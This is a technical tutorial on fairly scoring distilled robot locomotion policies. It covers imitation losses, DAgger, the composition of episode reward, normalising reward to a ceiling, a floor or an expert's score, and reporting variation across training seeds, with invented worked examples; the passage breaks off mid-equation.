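# Evaluating distilled robot policies fairly: normalising episode reward to the best achievable score and reporting variation across seeds

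## What is a distilled robot policy, and what is its episode reward?

A robot policy is a function, in current practice a neural network, that takes in what a robot senses at one moment and returns what its motors should do next. To make a distilled policy, researchers first train one network, the teacher, on a task, and then train a second network, the student, to copy the teacher's actions. They usually evaluate the student by letting it control a simulated robot for a fixed time and adding up the points it collects. This total is the episode reward.

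The points come from reinforcement learning, the method that trains the teacher. Time runs in short steps. At each step the policy receives an observation and picks an action, a simulator computes how the robot moves, and a reward function, which the researchers wrote beforehand, turns the outcome into a number $r_t$. Training changes the network's weights little by little so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Gadde, Dugar and colleagues (2025), in *No More Blind Spots*, a study of a two-legged robot with cameras, write the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

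$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting for walking robots, a reward 100 steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

### Teacher and student

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) introduced the method under that name in *Policy Distillation*. They wanted smaller networks that played Atari video games as well as their teachers. Students with a fifteenth of the teacher's weights matched their teachers over ten games, and students with 4% of the weights averaged 84% of the teachers' scores.

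Training a student means driving down an imitation loss, a number that measures how far the student's output lies from the teacher's. Robot actions are mostly continuous (a target angle for each joint, say), and there the usual loss is the mean squared error:

$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert a_t^{S}-a_t^{T}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $a_t^S$ and $a_t^T$ are the student's and teacher's actions at step $t$, and $n$ is the number of action components, which is 12 for a four-legged robot with three motors per leg. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) uses this loss but clips the teacher's actions to the range that the robot can execute, which they sometimes exceed. Without clipping, the student would learn to reproduce the excess, which never reaches the motors.

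Many policies return a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. The natural loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part:

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s_t)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_S(a\mid s_t)}\right]$$

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. If both policies are bell curves with the same fixed width $\sigma$ for every joint, the KL divergence reduces to the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the same student minimises both losses.

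Researchers distilled Atari-playing policies to save computation. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, points out that this is no longer the typical reason in reinforcement learning, where networks tend to be small already, and that robotics uses distillation largely to change a policy's inputs. A simulator can give the teacher privileged information, such as the exact shape of the terrain, the friction under each foot and the true speed of the body. A real robot has joint sensors, a gyroscope and perhaps a camera. The teacher therefore learns the task with the privileged information, and the student learns to imitate the teacher from the inputs it will have on the hardware. Distillation can also reduce the computation needed for training. Gadde and colleagues' robot has four depth cameras, and rendering their images throughout reinforcement learning would have been impractically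 slow. They trained the teacher on height maps, which are faster to compute, and needed rendered images only for the student's shorter training.

The imitation gap is the reward a student loses because its teacher acts on information the student lacks. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) withheld foot-contact data from their teacher partly because of this gap. Their student learned from the task reward as well as the imitation loss. This mixture is now common, so a "distilled" policy was not always trained by imitation alone.

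### Letting the student drive

The simplest way to train a student is to record the teacher controlling the robot and fit the student to the recording. This tends to fail on long tasks. For example, if the student sets one hip angle slightly wrong, the body tilts a little further than it ever did under the teacher. The recording has no example of that tilt, so the student's next action is worse, and the robot drifts into states the student was never trained on.

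*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost that this drift can cause. Suppose the student chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and each step has a cost of at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the student's extra cost can reach $T^2\epsilon$, which is 100 for 1,000 steps and one mistake in 10,000. If the error rate $\epsilon$ instead holds in the states that the *student* visits, the bound becomes $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 10$ and the same error rate and number of steps, the extra cost is at most 1.

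Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims for that better bound by changing who controls the robot during data collection:

1. Run the expert, record states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student, and have the expert label every state the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these labelled states to the data, refit the student on everything, and repeat from step 2.

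The case is, if anything, stronger for robots. The $T^2$ bound applies to choices that are either right or wrong, but robot actions are often continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the system and the expert are smooth and stable. It also proves that in unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this growth. A simulated teacher makes the remedy practical because it can label millions of states, far more than a human demonstrator could.

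Letting the student drive helps more on some tasks than others. Spigler compared student-driven with teacher-driven distillation into smaller networks. On randomly generated video games, the student-driven version reached 78% of the teacher's score and the teacher-driven version reached 72%. On four simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or hop, both reached 99%. However, unlike a camera-driven robot, these students had the same observations as their teachers.

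*SOLO* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls training a privileged teacher and then a student with onboard sensors the standard recipe for legged locomotion. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this recipe for a four-legged robot that climbs platforms and jumps gaps. The teacher received a map of 162 ground heights around the robot, while the student received two small depth images from a forward camera instead. During distillation, the student controlled 4,096 simulated robots, and the frozen teacher computed its own action for each state they reached. Training reduced the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, along with some further terms that taught the student when to ignore a corrupted camera image. The two stages took about four and a half hours in total on one graphics card.

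### What the episode reward adds up

The episode reward is the sum of all rewards in one episode:

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Researchers also call the episode reward the return. Training usually maximises the discounted version above, but researchers normally report the undiscounted sum.

What goes into $r_t$ for a walking robot is a matter of design, but the designs resemble each other. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical one. A command fixes the speed and turning rate at which the robot should move, and the reward at each step is

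$$r_t=\Delta t\left[\,1.0\,e^{-\lVert v^*-v\rVert^2/0.25}+0.5\,e^{-(\omega^*-\omega)^2/0.25}-\text{penalties}\right]$$

with a small extra term for long strides. $v^*$ and $v$ are the commanded and actual horizontal velocities, $\omega^*$ and $\omega$ the commanded and actual turning rates, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, 0.02 seconds. Each exponential equals 1 when the robot follows the command exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so a tracking term can never be worth more than its weight. The penalties cover such things as bouncing, high motor torque, jerky changes of action and knocking a knee against a step.

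An episode lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps at 50 steps per second. Perfect speed tracking earns 1,000 × 0.02 × 1.0 = 20 points, and perfect turning earns another 10. A robot that is always 0.25 m/s off its commanded speed gets about 15.6 of the 20 points, and one that is always 0.5 m/s off gets about 7.4. A body that bobs up and down at a typical 0.1 m/s loses 0.8 points over the episode. Falling loses much more because it ends the episode. A robot that walks perfectly but falls after five seconds collects at most 7.5 tracking points.

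Episode reward also depends on the terrain and the commands. Rudin and colleagues normally move a robot to harder ground as it improves. They had to switch this off to compare policies by total reward, because a better policy would otherwise have earned a lower score.

Success rate, by contrast, is the share of episodes in which the robot achieves a stated goal. Rudin and colleagues count a success when the robot crosses the terrain without its body touching anything. Sun and colleagues, testing on real hardware, require a crossing without a fall, a reset or human help. Success rate is easy to understand but doesn't measure how well the robot performed the task. Reward measures performance at every step, but a large difference in reliability can produce only a small difference in reward. Wang and colleagues tested their student against a simpler one on an uphill slope with badly corrupted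 camera images. Their student's average reward for tracking forward speed was 0.79, against 0.76 for the simpler one, while the success rates were 99% and 79%.

### Why a low imitation loss does not guarantee a high reward

Imitation loss can be a poor way to rank students, even though it is available at the end of training without running any episodes. The loss is an average over the states used to compute it. If those are the teacher's states, it doesn't measure how closely the student matches the teacher in the states the student itself will reach.

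Even over the right states, the average treats errors of the same size alike, though their effects differ. A slightly wrong joint angle may do nothing while the leg swings through open air, but the same error at the edge of a stepping stone can make the robot fall. To address this, Sun and colleagues subtract from the student's reward a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher at the *next* state, so that training also discourages actions that lead to trouble later. Their student progressed to harder terrain than one trained on reward plus the ordinary squared error.

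In an early example from Rusu and colleagues, a student with the same architecture as its teacher minimised the squared error successfully but scored 34% of the teacher's points on the game Breakout, while a student trained with the KL loss scored 95%. The teacher's outputs estimated how much each move was worth, and the player takes the move with the highest estimate. Two moves often have nearly equal estimates, so a tiny error can change which one the player chooses. This exact mechanism does not apply to joint angles. The squared-error student also beat its teacher on another game, Q*bert.

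Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a robot arm and measured their action error on 25 human demonstrations kept out of training. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In nearly every attempt, the arm never left its rest position. The arm never stays there in the demonstrations, because the person demonstrating always moved. This mismatch between error and success is partly an artefact, because the error covered a longer stretch of future actions for some policies than for others. The policies also learned only from recordings, whereas a DAgger-style student would have encountered the motionless arm during training and received a label for it. But even among policies of the same kind, the error missed differences. Four training runs on the same 200 demonstrations had errors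 within about 1% of each other, but the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of 10 attempts.

### Runs, episodes and seed scores

Results like those four runs are the reason for keeping track of where a score comes from. A training seed is the number that starts the random number generator for one complete training of a policy. It fixes the network's initial weights and the random sampling during training, and "run" is another word for one such training. An evaluation episode is a test episode of a policy whose training is over. Commands, terrain and pushes differ from episode to episode, so one episode reward says little, and researchers average over $M$ of them:

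$$\text{seed score}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}G_j$$

One run gives one seed score, however large $M$ is.

An invented example will serve from here on. Students A and B are two student designs that learn from one teacher to make a four-legged robot walk at a commanded speed. Each design goes through training several times:

```
one teacher (trained by reward, then frozen)
 |
 +-- student A, seed 1 --> many evaluation episodes --> one seed score
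 +-- student A, seed 2 --> many evaluation episodes --> one seed score
 +-- student A, further seeds ...
 |
 +-- student B, seed 1 --> many evaluation episodes --> one seed score
 +-- student B, seed 2 --> many evaluation episodes --> one seed score
 +-- student B, further seeds ...
```

Published studies differ widely in how much of this tree they cover. Rudin and colleagues trained each configuration five times and plotted the mean episode reward and its standard deviation across the five runs. Wang and colleagues compared students using 100 evaluation episodes for each policy and terrain, but did not report how much the results would change with a second training run. Spigler used five seeds and trained a separate teacher for each, so the scores include random variation from both the teacher's and the student's training.

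## How is episode reward turned into a share of the best possible score?

The size of a seed's score depends on how the reward function was written. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes more than 70 walking experiments that an AI agent ran on one four-legged robot. At one stage the agent raised the reward weights for following the commanded speed and turning rate from 5 and 2.5 to 7 and 3.5. Total reward rose from about 116 to about 155, but the robot walked no better. The tracking reward divided by its own weight stayed at about 0.88, and the velocity error rose slightly, from about 0.29 to 0.32.

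Raw rewards from different tasks are even harder to compare. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what random actions and an "optimal" policy earn on standard simulated tasks. The two scores are 19 and 3,226 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and −289 and 10,574 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. A policy that earns 3,000 points has therefore covered 93% of the distance from random to optimal on Hopper but only 30% on HalfCheetah. Averaging raw rewards doesn't solve the problem. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) describes two humanoid-robot tasks with success thresholds of 12,000 points for reaching and 700 for walking, so an average over the two would mostly measure reaching.

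### The two formulas

Researchers usually rescale the reward in one of two ways. The simpler one divides by the best possible score:

$$\text{ceiling score}=\frac{R}{R_{\max}}$$

The other first subtracts what a trivial policy earns:

$$\text{floor-subtracted score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{floor}}}{R_{\max}-R_{\text{floor}}}$$

$R$ is the seed score, or the mean of several seed scores. $R_{\text{floor}}$ is the floor, the episode reward of a policy that stands still or acts at random. The simplest way to obtain $R_{\max}$ is to use the ceiling, the largest reward per step times the number of steps.

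A ceiling score of 1 means the policy earned the maximum at every step. A ceiling score of 0 means rewards and penalties cancelled out, which could be a terrible result on one task and a decent one on another. The floor-subtracted score has a clearer zero, because 0 means the policy matched the trivial policy and a negative value means it did worse. A value of 0.8 means the policy covered 80% of the distance from floor to ceiling, not that the robot walked at 80% of the commanded speed or succeeded in 80% of its attempts. If the score exceeds 1, $R_{\max}$ was not an upper bound. This can happen on the humanoid tasks above, where the reference is only a threshold for completing the task.

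Subtracting the floor matters most on tasks where random actions already score high. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) lists random-action scores of 273 for crawling and 2 for walking on the same humanoid benchmark, with a reference score of 700 for both. A policy that earns 350 points on each task would have a ceiling score of 0.50 on both. With the floor subtracted, it still has 0.50 for walking but only 0.18 for crawling. For the DeepMind Control tasks, the same paper divides by 1,000 without subtracting a floor. This is often harmless, since random actions earn nothing on some of those tasks.

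Some papers also clip the result. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the floor-subtracted score to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 1,000. This keeps scores between 0 and 1,000 but loses information, because a policy that does much worse than random gets the same 0 as the random policy, and a student that beats the expert gets the same 1,000 as the expert.

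### Students A and B

The invented reward has the tracking weights that Rudin and colleagues use, 1.0 for speed and 0.5 for turning, along with some penalties. Its steps and episodes are also as long as theirs, so the ceiling is

$$R_{\max}=(1.0+0.5)\times 0.02\times 1{,}000=30$$

Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two weights for a real four-legged robot. They also add a bonus when a foot stays in the air for more than half a second. The invented reward leaves out this bonus, which would stop 30 from being a strict upper bound.

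Standing still earns 6 points. That may seem generous, but the tracking terms never fall quite to zero. For example, a motionless robot that should be walking at 1 m/s and turning at 0.4 radians per second collects about 0.4 points for speed and 5.3 for turning. The teacher earns 27. Each student design goes through five training runs, with these invented seed scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
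|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 25.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| Student B | 24.6 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 24.6 |

Student A's ceiling score is 25.7/30 = 0.857, and B's is 0.820. Subtracting the floor of 6 from both the reward and the ceiling lowers A's score to (25.7 − 6)/(30 − 6) = 0.821 and B's to 0.775.

Suppose someone adds a survival bonus, a small reward for every step in which the robot has not fallen. Such bonuses are common, and Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of a widely used robot simulator, includes one. Suppose also that the bonus is worth 4 points over a full episode and that no robot in the example ever falls. Every policy then gains 4 points, including the one that stands still, and the ceiling rises to 34.

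| | Ceiling score | Ceiling score with bonus | Floor-subtracted score | Floor-subtracted score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Student A | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| Student B | 0.820 | 0.841 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Standing still | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 |

All the ceiling scores have gone up and the gap between A and B has narrowed, although no policy's gait has changed. With a bonus of 70 points, the students would score 0.957 and 0.946 and look almost perfect.

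The floor-subtracted score stays put because it is invariant to shift and scale. If a change to the reward turns every total $R$ into $aR+c$, with $a$ positive, then

$$\frac{(aR+c)-(aR_{\text{floor}}+c)}{(aR_{\max}+c)-(aR_{\text{floor}}+c)}=\frac{R-R_{\text{floor}}}{R_{\max}-R_{\text{floor}}}$$

The constant $c$ cancels in each difference, and the factor $a$ cancels in the fraction. The ceiling score stays the same only under a change of scale, such as doubling every reward weight.

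On a single task, neither formula changes which student is ahead, provided $R_{\max}$ is positive and the same for both. Normalising also doesn't strengthen the evidence that A and B differ, because it scales the spread between runs and the difference between means by the same factor. B's best and worst runs are 2.7 points apart, which is 2.45 times the 1.1-point difference between the two means. Dividing by 30 turns these gaps into 0.090 and 0.037, and using the floor turns them into 0.113 and 0.046, but the ratio stays at 2.45.

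The percentage by which one policy beats another depends on where the scale's zero is set. Student A is 4.5% ahead of B in raw points, 3.8% ahead when both scores include the survival bonus, and 5.9% ahead when the floor is subtracted from both. A paper can honestly report any of the three, so a percentage improvement means little unless the paper also gives the zero point.

### Where the formulas break

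Dividing episode reward by the best possible score can fail when rewards are negative. In MountainCar, a classic test problem, a small car must get up a hill and receives −1 for every step until it arrives or 200 steps have passed. The theoretical upper limit is 0, which can't be used as a divisor. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the conventional "solved" score as its upper reference. But dividing by a negative reference gives worse policies higher scores. With a reference of −100, a policy at −150 gets 1.5 and one at −200 gets 2.0. Subtracting a floor of −200 from both the reward and the reference before dividing puts the policies in the right order, at 0.5 and 0.

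*R2R2* (2026) handles negative totals differently, by subtracting a baseline algorithm's score, dividing by the absolute value of that score and adding 1. This keeps scores in the right order, but the result changes if a constant is added to every score, and it becomes very large in magnitude if the baseline score is close to zero.

The survival bonus was a constant shift only because every robot finished every episode. If student B fell halfway through one episode in ten, its average bonus would drop from 4 points to 3.8, and its floor-subtracted score would drop from 0.775 to 0.767 even if its other rewards stayed the same. That drop is arguably deserved, but the penalty for a fall would differ between papers that use different bonuses, and no rescaling of the totals can correct for this.

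The sign of the reward matters too. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built two tiny tasks in which the learner can end the episode or keep going. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and an optimal one got 1. Two implementations of the imitation method GAIL matched the expert when the reward was +1 and did worse than random when it was −1. A third showed the opposite pattern. The high scores came from a built-in bias towards long or short episodes and had little to do with skill.

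Success can also end an episode. In *LOAD*, the beam-walking study that clipped its teacher's actions, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) stop the episode once all four feet reach the far platform. The positive terms of their reward have weights that add up to 3.5, so if each term peaks at 1, a full 20-second episode could earn 70 points. But a robot that successfully crosses a 3-metre beam at 0.6 m/s takes about five seconds and collects at most 17.5 points, a quarter of that maximum. Ren and colleagues compare their student policies by success rate.

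Where the aim is to follow a commanded speed for a fixed time, Li and colleagues offer a measure that copes with falls:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon}=\frac{\varepsilon\,k_f+(K-k_f)}{K}$$

$K$ is the full episode length in steps, $k_f$ is the step at which the robot falls (or $K$ if it doesn't), and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage tracking error up to that point. Every step after a fall counts as a 100% error. A robot with a 10% tracking error that falls at step 250 of 1,000 therefore has an overall error of 77.5%, compared with 10% if it doesn't fall.

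The episode reward and the ceiling must either both be discounted sums or both be undiscounted. The ceiling of the invented task is 30 points undiscounted, but only about 3 at $\gamma=0.99$. Even when the two match, the choice of discounting can change the score a lot. A robot that walks perfectly for five seconds and then falls earns 25% of the undiscounted ceiling but 92% of the discounted one, because at that discount factor most of the total comes from the first few seconds.

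Normalising corrects for differences in the scale of the reward between papers, but not for differences in its shape. *Around the World* (2026) uses tracking weights of 3.0 and 1.5 for a 270-gram four-legged robot, three times those of the invented example. Its speed term is also far stricter. A robot that is 0.1 m/s off its commanded speed keeps about 14% of that term, compared with 96% under the reward of Rudin and colleagues. Both rewards may be sensible for robots of such different sizes, but a normalised score of 0.8 corresponds to very different walking under each.

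Within one paper, the simple solution is to score every student with the same reward, even if the students trained on different losses. *MARCH* (2026) does this for a humanoid robot that crosses stepping stones. Its students learned only from an imitation loss, and the evaluation applied the teacher's full training reward to all of them. For comparisons between papers, a measure that doesn't depend on the reward is safer. *ROOT* (2026) searches for new reward functions, so it can't use any one of them as the standard for comparison. Instead, it computes its metrics directly from the simulator's record of the robot's motion. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, it multiplies mean forward speed by mean survival.

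### An expert in place of the floor

Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, replace the trivial policy with a competent one. They study learning methods that can consult an existing hand-tuned controller, the expert, during training, and they report the expert-normalised advantage:

$$\text{ENA}=\frac{J-J_{\exp}}{J_{\text{ref}}-J_{\exp}}$$

$J$ is the method's mean episode reward, $J_{\exp}$ is the expert's, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is a ceiling equal to the largest reward per step times the number of steps. A value of 0 means the method matches the expert, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative value means it does worse than the expert. ENA uses the same formula as the floor-subtracted score, with the expert's reward as the floor, so it is also invariant to shift and scale.

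The comparison covers SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that never consults the expert, and five methods that do. For each task, the table gives the best method's score, averaged over the middle half of 50 or 100 runs. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Task | Ceiling | Expert | Best learned policy | Share of ceiling | ENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane3DCircle (fly an aircraft in a circle) | 10,000 | 4,766 | 9,651 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
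| FourTank (control water levels) | 500 | 246 | 250.4 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| GlassFurnace (control a furnace) | 5,760 | 4,315 | 5,424 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheetahRun (make a simulated cheetah run) | 1,000 | 291 | 817.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A low share of the ceiling can mean that the policy is weak or that no policy can get near the ceiling. On FourTank, the expert earns only 49% of the ceiling of 500, but that is 98% of the best score that any of the six methods reached. All six have an ENA between about −0.03 and 0.02. Someone who saw only the ENA might conclude that the methods had failed, but more likely most of the gap to 500 can't be closed, at least within the million training steps that each run had. Berthelot and colleagues leave open whether longer training would help, and they advise deploying the expert as it is for this task.

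The paper's text also lists GlassFurnace among the tasks where no method beat the expert, but in its results all six methods scored about 1,100 points above the expert.

ENA has no lower limit. On the aircraft task, plain SAC ended at −6,099 points, which is an ENA of −2.08. ENA also magnifies differences when the expert's score is close to the ceiling. With the teacher from the invented example as the expert, A's ENA is (25.7 − 27)/(30 − 27) = −0.43 and B's is −0.80. The gap between them and the scatter between runs are both eight times as wide as on the floor-subtracted scale. A teacher may also be the wrong yardstick for a student, because it may act on information that the student never gets.

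### What one number hides

Two robots can earn the same total in completely different ways. Here are three invented robots with the reward from the example:

| | Speed tracking (of 20) | Turning (of 10) | Penalties | Total | Ceiling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but rough on its motors | 20 | 10 | −6 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Smooth but slightly off its command | 18 | 8 | −2 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Perfect for 16 seconds, then falls | 16 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 0.80 |

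Total simulated reward may not show which policy is better, even when the gaits look alike. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) describes training eight distilled students for a two-legged robot and choosing among them by how well they walked on the real machine, not by their simulated reward.

A single measure other than reward has the same weakness. Khandelwal and Gupta trained two kinds of policy on the same terrain with the same reward, and both survived most episodes, one by walking and the other by standing still. Their total rewards did differ, at more than 60 points against fewer than 10.

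In a later pair of their runs, the total reward was misleading because the tracking weights differed. The first run, with weights of 8 for speed and 4 for the other tracking term, reached 174.1 points, and the second, with weights of 7 and 3.5, reached 153.4. Dividing each total by its speed weight gives 21.8 and 21.9, which removes the first run's 13% lead. This correction is rough because the other reward terms did not grow with the tracking weights. The velocity error, which doesn't depend on the weights, was 0.282 in the first run and 0.263 in the second.

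Printing each reward term next to the normalised score takes little extra work, since the simulator already computes them all. Khandelwal and Gupta do this for their best run. Speed tracking earned about 6 of a possible 7 points (86%), turning earned about 2.7 of 3.5 (77%), and the largest penalty took away about 0.4. Turning was further from its maximum as a share, but speed had slightly more points left to gain, about 1.0 compared with 0.8.

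## Where does the best possible score come from?

The invented walking task has an obvious $R_{\max}$ because every term in its reward has a known maximum. Many tasks have no such limit, and where one exists, real policies may be unable to reach it. Researchers therefore also use other references, such as the best score in their own experiments, an expert's score, the score of a controller with perfect information, or an optimum built into the task.

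### The reward bound

The simplest reference is the highest score the reward design allows. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks, each step earns between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Scores therefore run from 0 to 1,000, as Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) note in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Calculating this maximum takes no experiment, it never changes, and no policy can exceed it.

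The method only works if the reward is bounded. In HalfCheetah, the reward grows with forward speed, so the highest possible score depends on the physics of the body and cannot be worked out from the reward function alone. For tasks like this, Tanaka and Mahmood use the lowest and highest scores from their own runs.

Even a valid ceiling may be unreachable. In the invented task, suppose the robot starts at rest, the command is 1 m/s with a turning rate of 0.4 radians per second, and the robot takes half a second to reach both at a constant rate. The speed term then loses

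$$\int_0^{0.5}\left[1-e^{-(1-t/0.5)^2/0.25}\right]dt\approx 0.28$$

points, and the turning term loses another 0.04. Together that is about 1% of the 30-point ceiling. If episodes lasted five seconds, the ceiling would be 7.5 points and the same start would cost 4% of it.

The movement itself costs more. These are rough figures for a good gait:

| Loss | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating from rest | half a second to reach the command | 0.3 |
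| Bobbing up and down | typically 0.1 m/s | 0.8 |
| Uneven forward speed | typically 0.05 m/s off the command | 0.2 |
| Torque and changes of action | invented | 0.7 |
| Total | | 2.0 |

By this estimate, the achievable optimum is about 28, but a gait that bobs less or uses less torque might score higher.

Student A's mean of 25.7 is 4.3 points below the ceiling, and on this estimate nearly half of that gap can't be closed. With 28 as $R_{\max}$, A's floor-subtracted score rises from 0.821 to 0.895 and B's from 0.775 to 0.845. A's score is still 5.9% higher than B's, because changing $R_{\max}$ multiplies both scores by the same factor. Normalising to the ceiling is more misleading when comparing different tasks, because the unreachable part may be 7% of the ceiling on one task and half of it on another.

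### The best score so far

If the reward has no useful bound, researchers can use the highest score that any run has reached as the reference. Whenever someone finds a better policy, this reference rises and every earlier normalised score falls, although the earlier policies haven't changed.

It also depends on how many runs people have tried. If $n$ seed scores come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the largest is

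$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+c_n\sigma,\qquad c_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. The constant $c_n$ is about 0.85 for 3 runs, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

Student B's five seed scores have a mean of 24.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. The expected best of five such runs is 25.9. With 100 runs of the same training method, it would be 27.4, which is higher than the teacher's 27, and B's mean would drop from 95% of the best run to 90%. The true expected best for 100 runs is probably somewhat lower, because real scores can't exceed the achievable optimum.

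The best observed score overestimates what a method usually achieves, but it usually underestimates the achievable optimum, since nobody may have found the best policy yet. It can exceed the optimum if a policy got lucky in a small number of evaluation episodes. Researchers can remove this bias by evaluating the best policy again on fresh episodes. The new score is an unbiased estimate of what that policy earns, so it can't exceed the optimum except through sampling error.

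### An expert's score

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, fixed a reference for each task and published it. D4RL is a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded data without trying anything out itself. Its score is the floor-subtracted score times 100, with an expert's score as $R_{\max}$. The floor is the average over 100 episodes of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. The expert differs from one group of tasks to another:

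| Tasks | What a score of 100 stands for |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d (simulated runners and walkers) | An agent trained with SAC |
| Adroit (a simulated hand) | A policy that imitated human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning |
| Maze2D (a ball in a maze), Flow (traffic) | The hand-designed controller that produced the data |
| AntMaze, FrankaKitchen, CARLA (maze walking, kitchen tasks, driving) | An estimate of the highest possible score |

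A score of 90 therefore means "almost as good as one particular trained agent" on HalfCheetah and "almost perfect" on AntMaze.

The reference scores for HalfCheetah are −280.18 and 12,135.0, as listed in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) gives those for the Adroit hand, including 96.26 and 3,076.83 for twirling a pen and −274.86 and 12,794.13 for hammering a nail. One normalised point therefore equals about 124 raw points on HalfCheetah and about 30 on the pen task. The references stay the same whether a policy learned from random, mediocre or expert data, so those results share one scale.

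A normalised score can exceed 100. In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided control of each simulated body among several agents that each saw only part of it. On Walker2d, agents that imitated the expert recordings averaged 106.02 over five seeds. Imitation rarely beats the policy it copies by much, so the reference score of 100 is probably a little below what the recorded expert earned.

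Expert policies also differ between papers. The "optimal" HalfCheetah policy in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* earns 10,574 points, which would be about 87 on the D4RL scale. The simulations may not be identical, but two equally good policies could be reported as "100% of optimal" in one paper and "87" in the other.

The D4RL references are useful because they stay fixed. Papers from 2026 still use the 2020 numbers, so their scores are comparable with older ones, even though a score of 100 is a poor guide to how much improvement is still possible.

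### A controller that knows the true state

The Maze2D reference comes from a planner that is given the maze and works out waypoints from the start to the goal. A simple controller then pushes the ball towards each waypoint in turn, with a force that depends on the ball's speed and its distance from the waypoint. Because this takes no training, the result doesn't vary with a training seed. However, a route through waypoints isn't necessarily the fastest, so a learned policy could beat this reference as well.

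A more ambitious approach is to search the simulator directly for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. For a walking robot, the resulting reference can be too low or too high. Because feet make and break contact, there are many gaits that small changes can't improve, and the search may settle on a mediocre one. Like the teacher, the planner also has privileged information. If that includes the timing of each push, it can brace the robot beforehand and reach a score that no policy reacting to pushes can match.

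Calculating the best possible score exactly is impractical. It would mean dividing all possible states into cells and working out the best action for each. A four-legged robot with 12 joints needs about 36 numbers to describe the positions and velocities of its body and joints. Splitting the range of each number into ten intervals would make $10^{36}$ cells.

### Tasks built backwards from the answer

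Researchers can choose an optimum first and construct a task to fit it, rather than search for the optimum of a given task. This approach is called converse optimality. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) extends it to systems with random noise. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) builds a wider benchmark on it. Both papers use costs, which are negative rewards, so lower is better.

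The state $s$ changes at each step according to

$$s_{k+1}=f(s_k)+g(s_k)\,a_k$$

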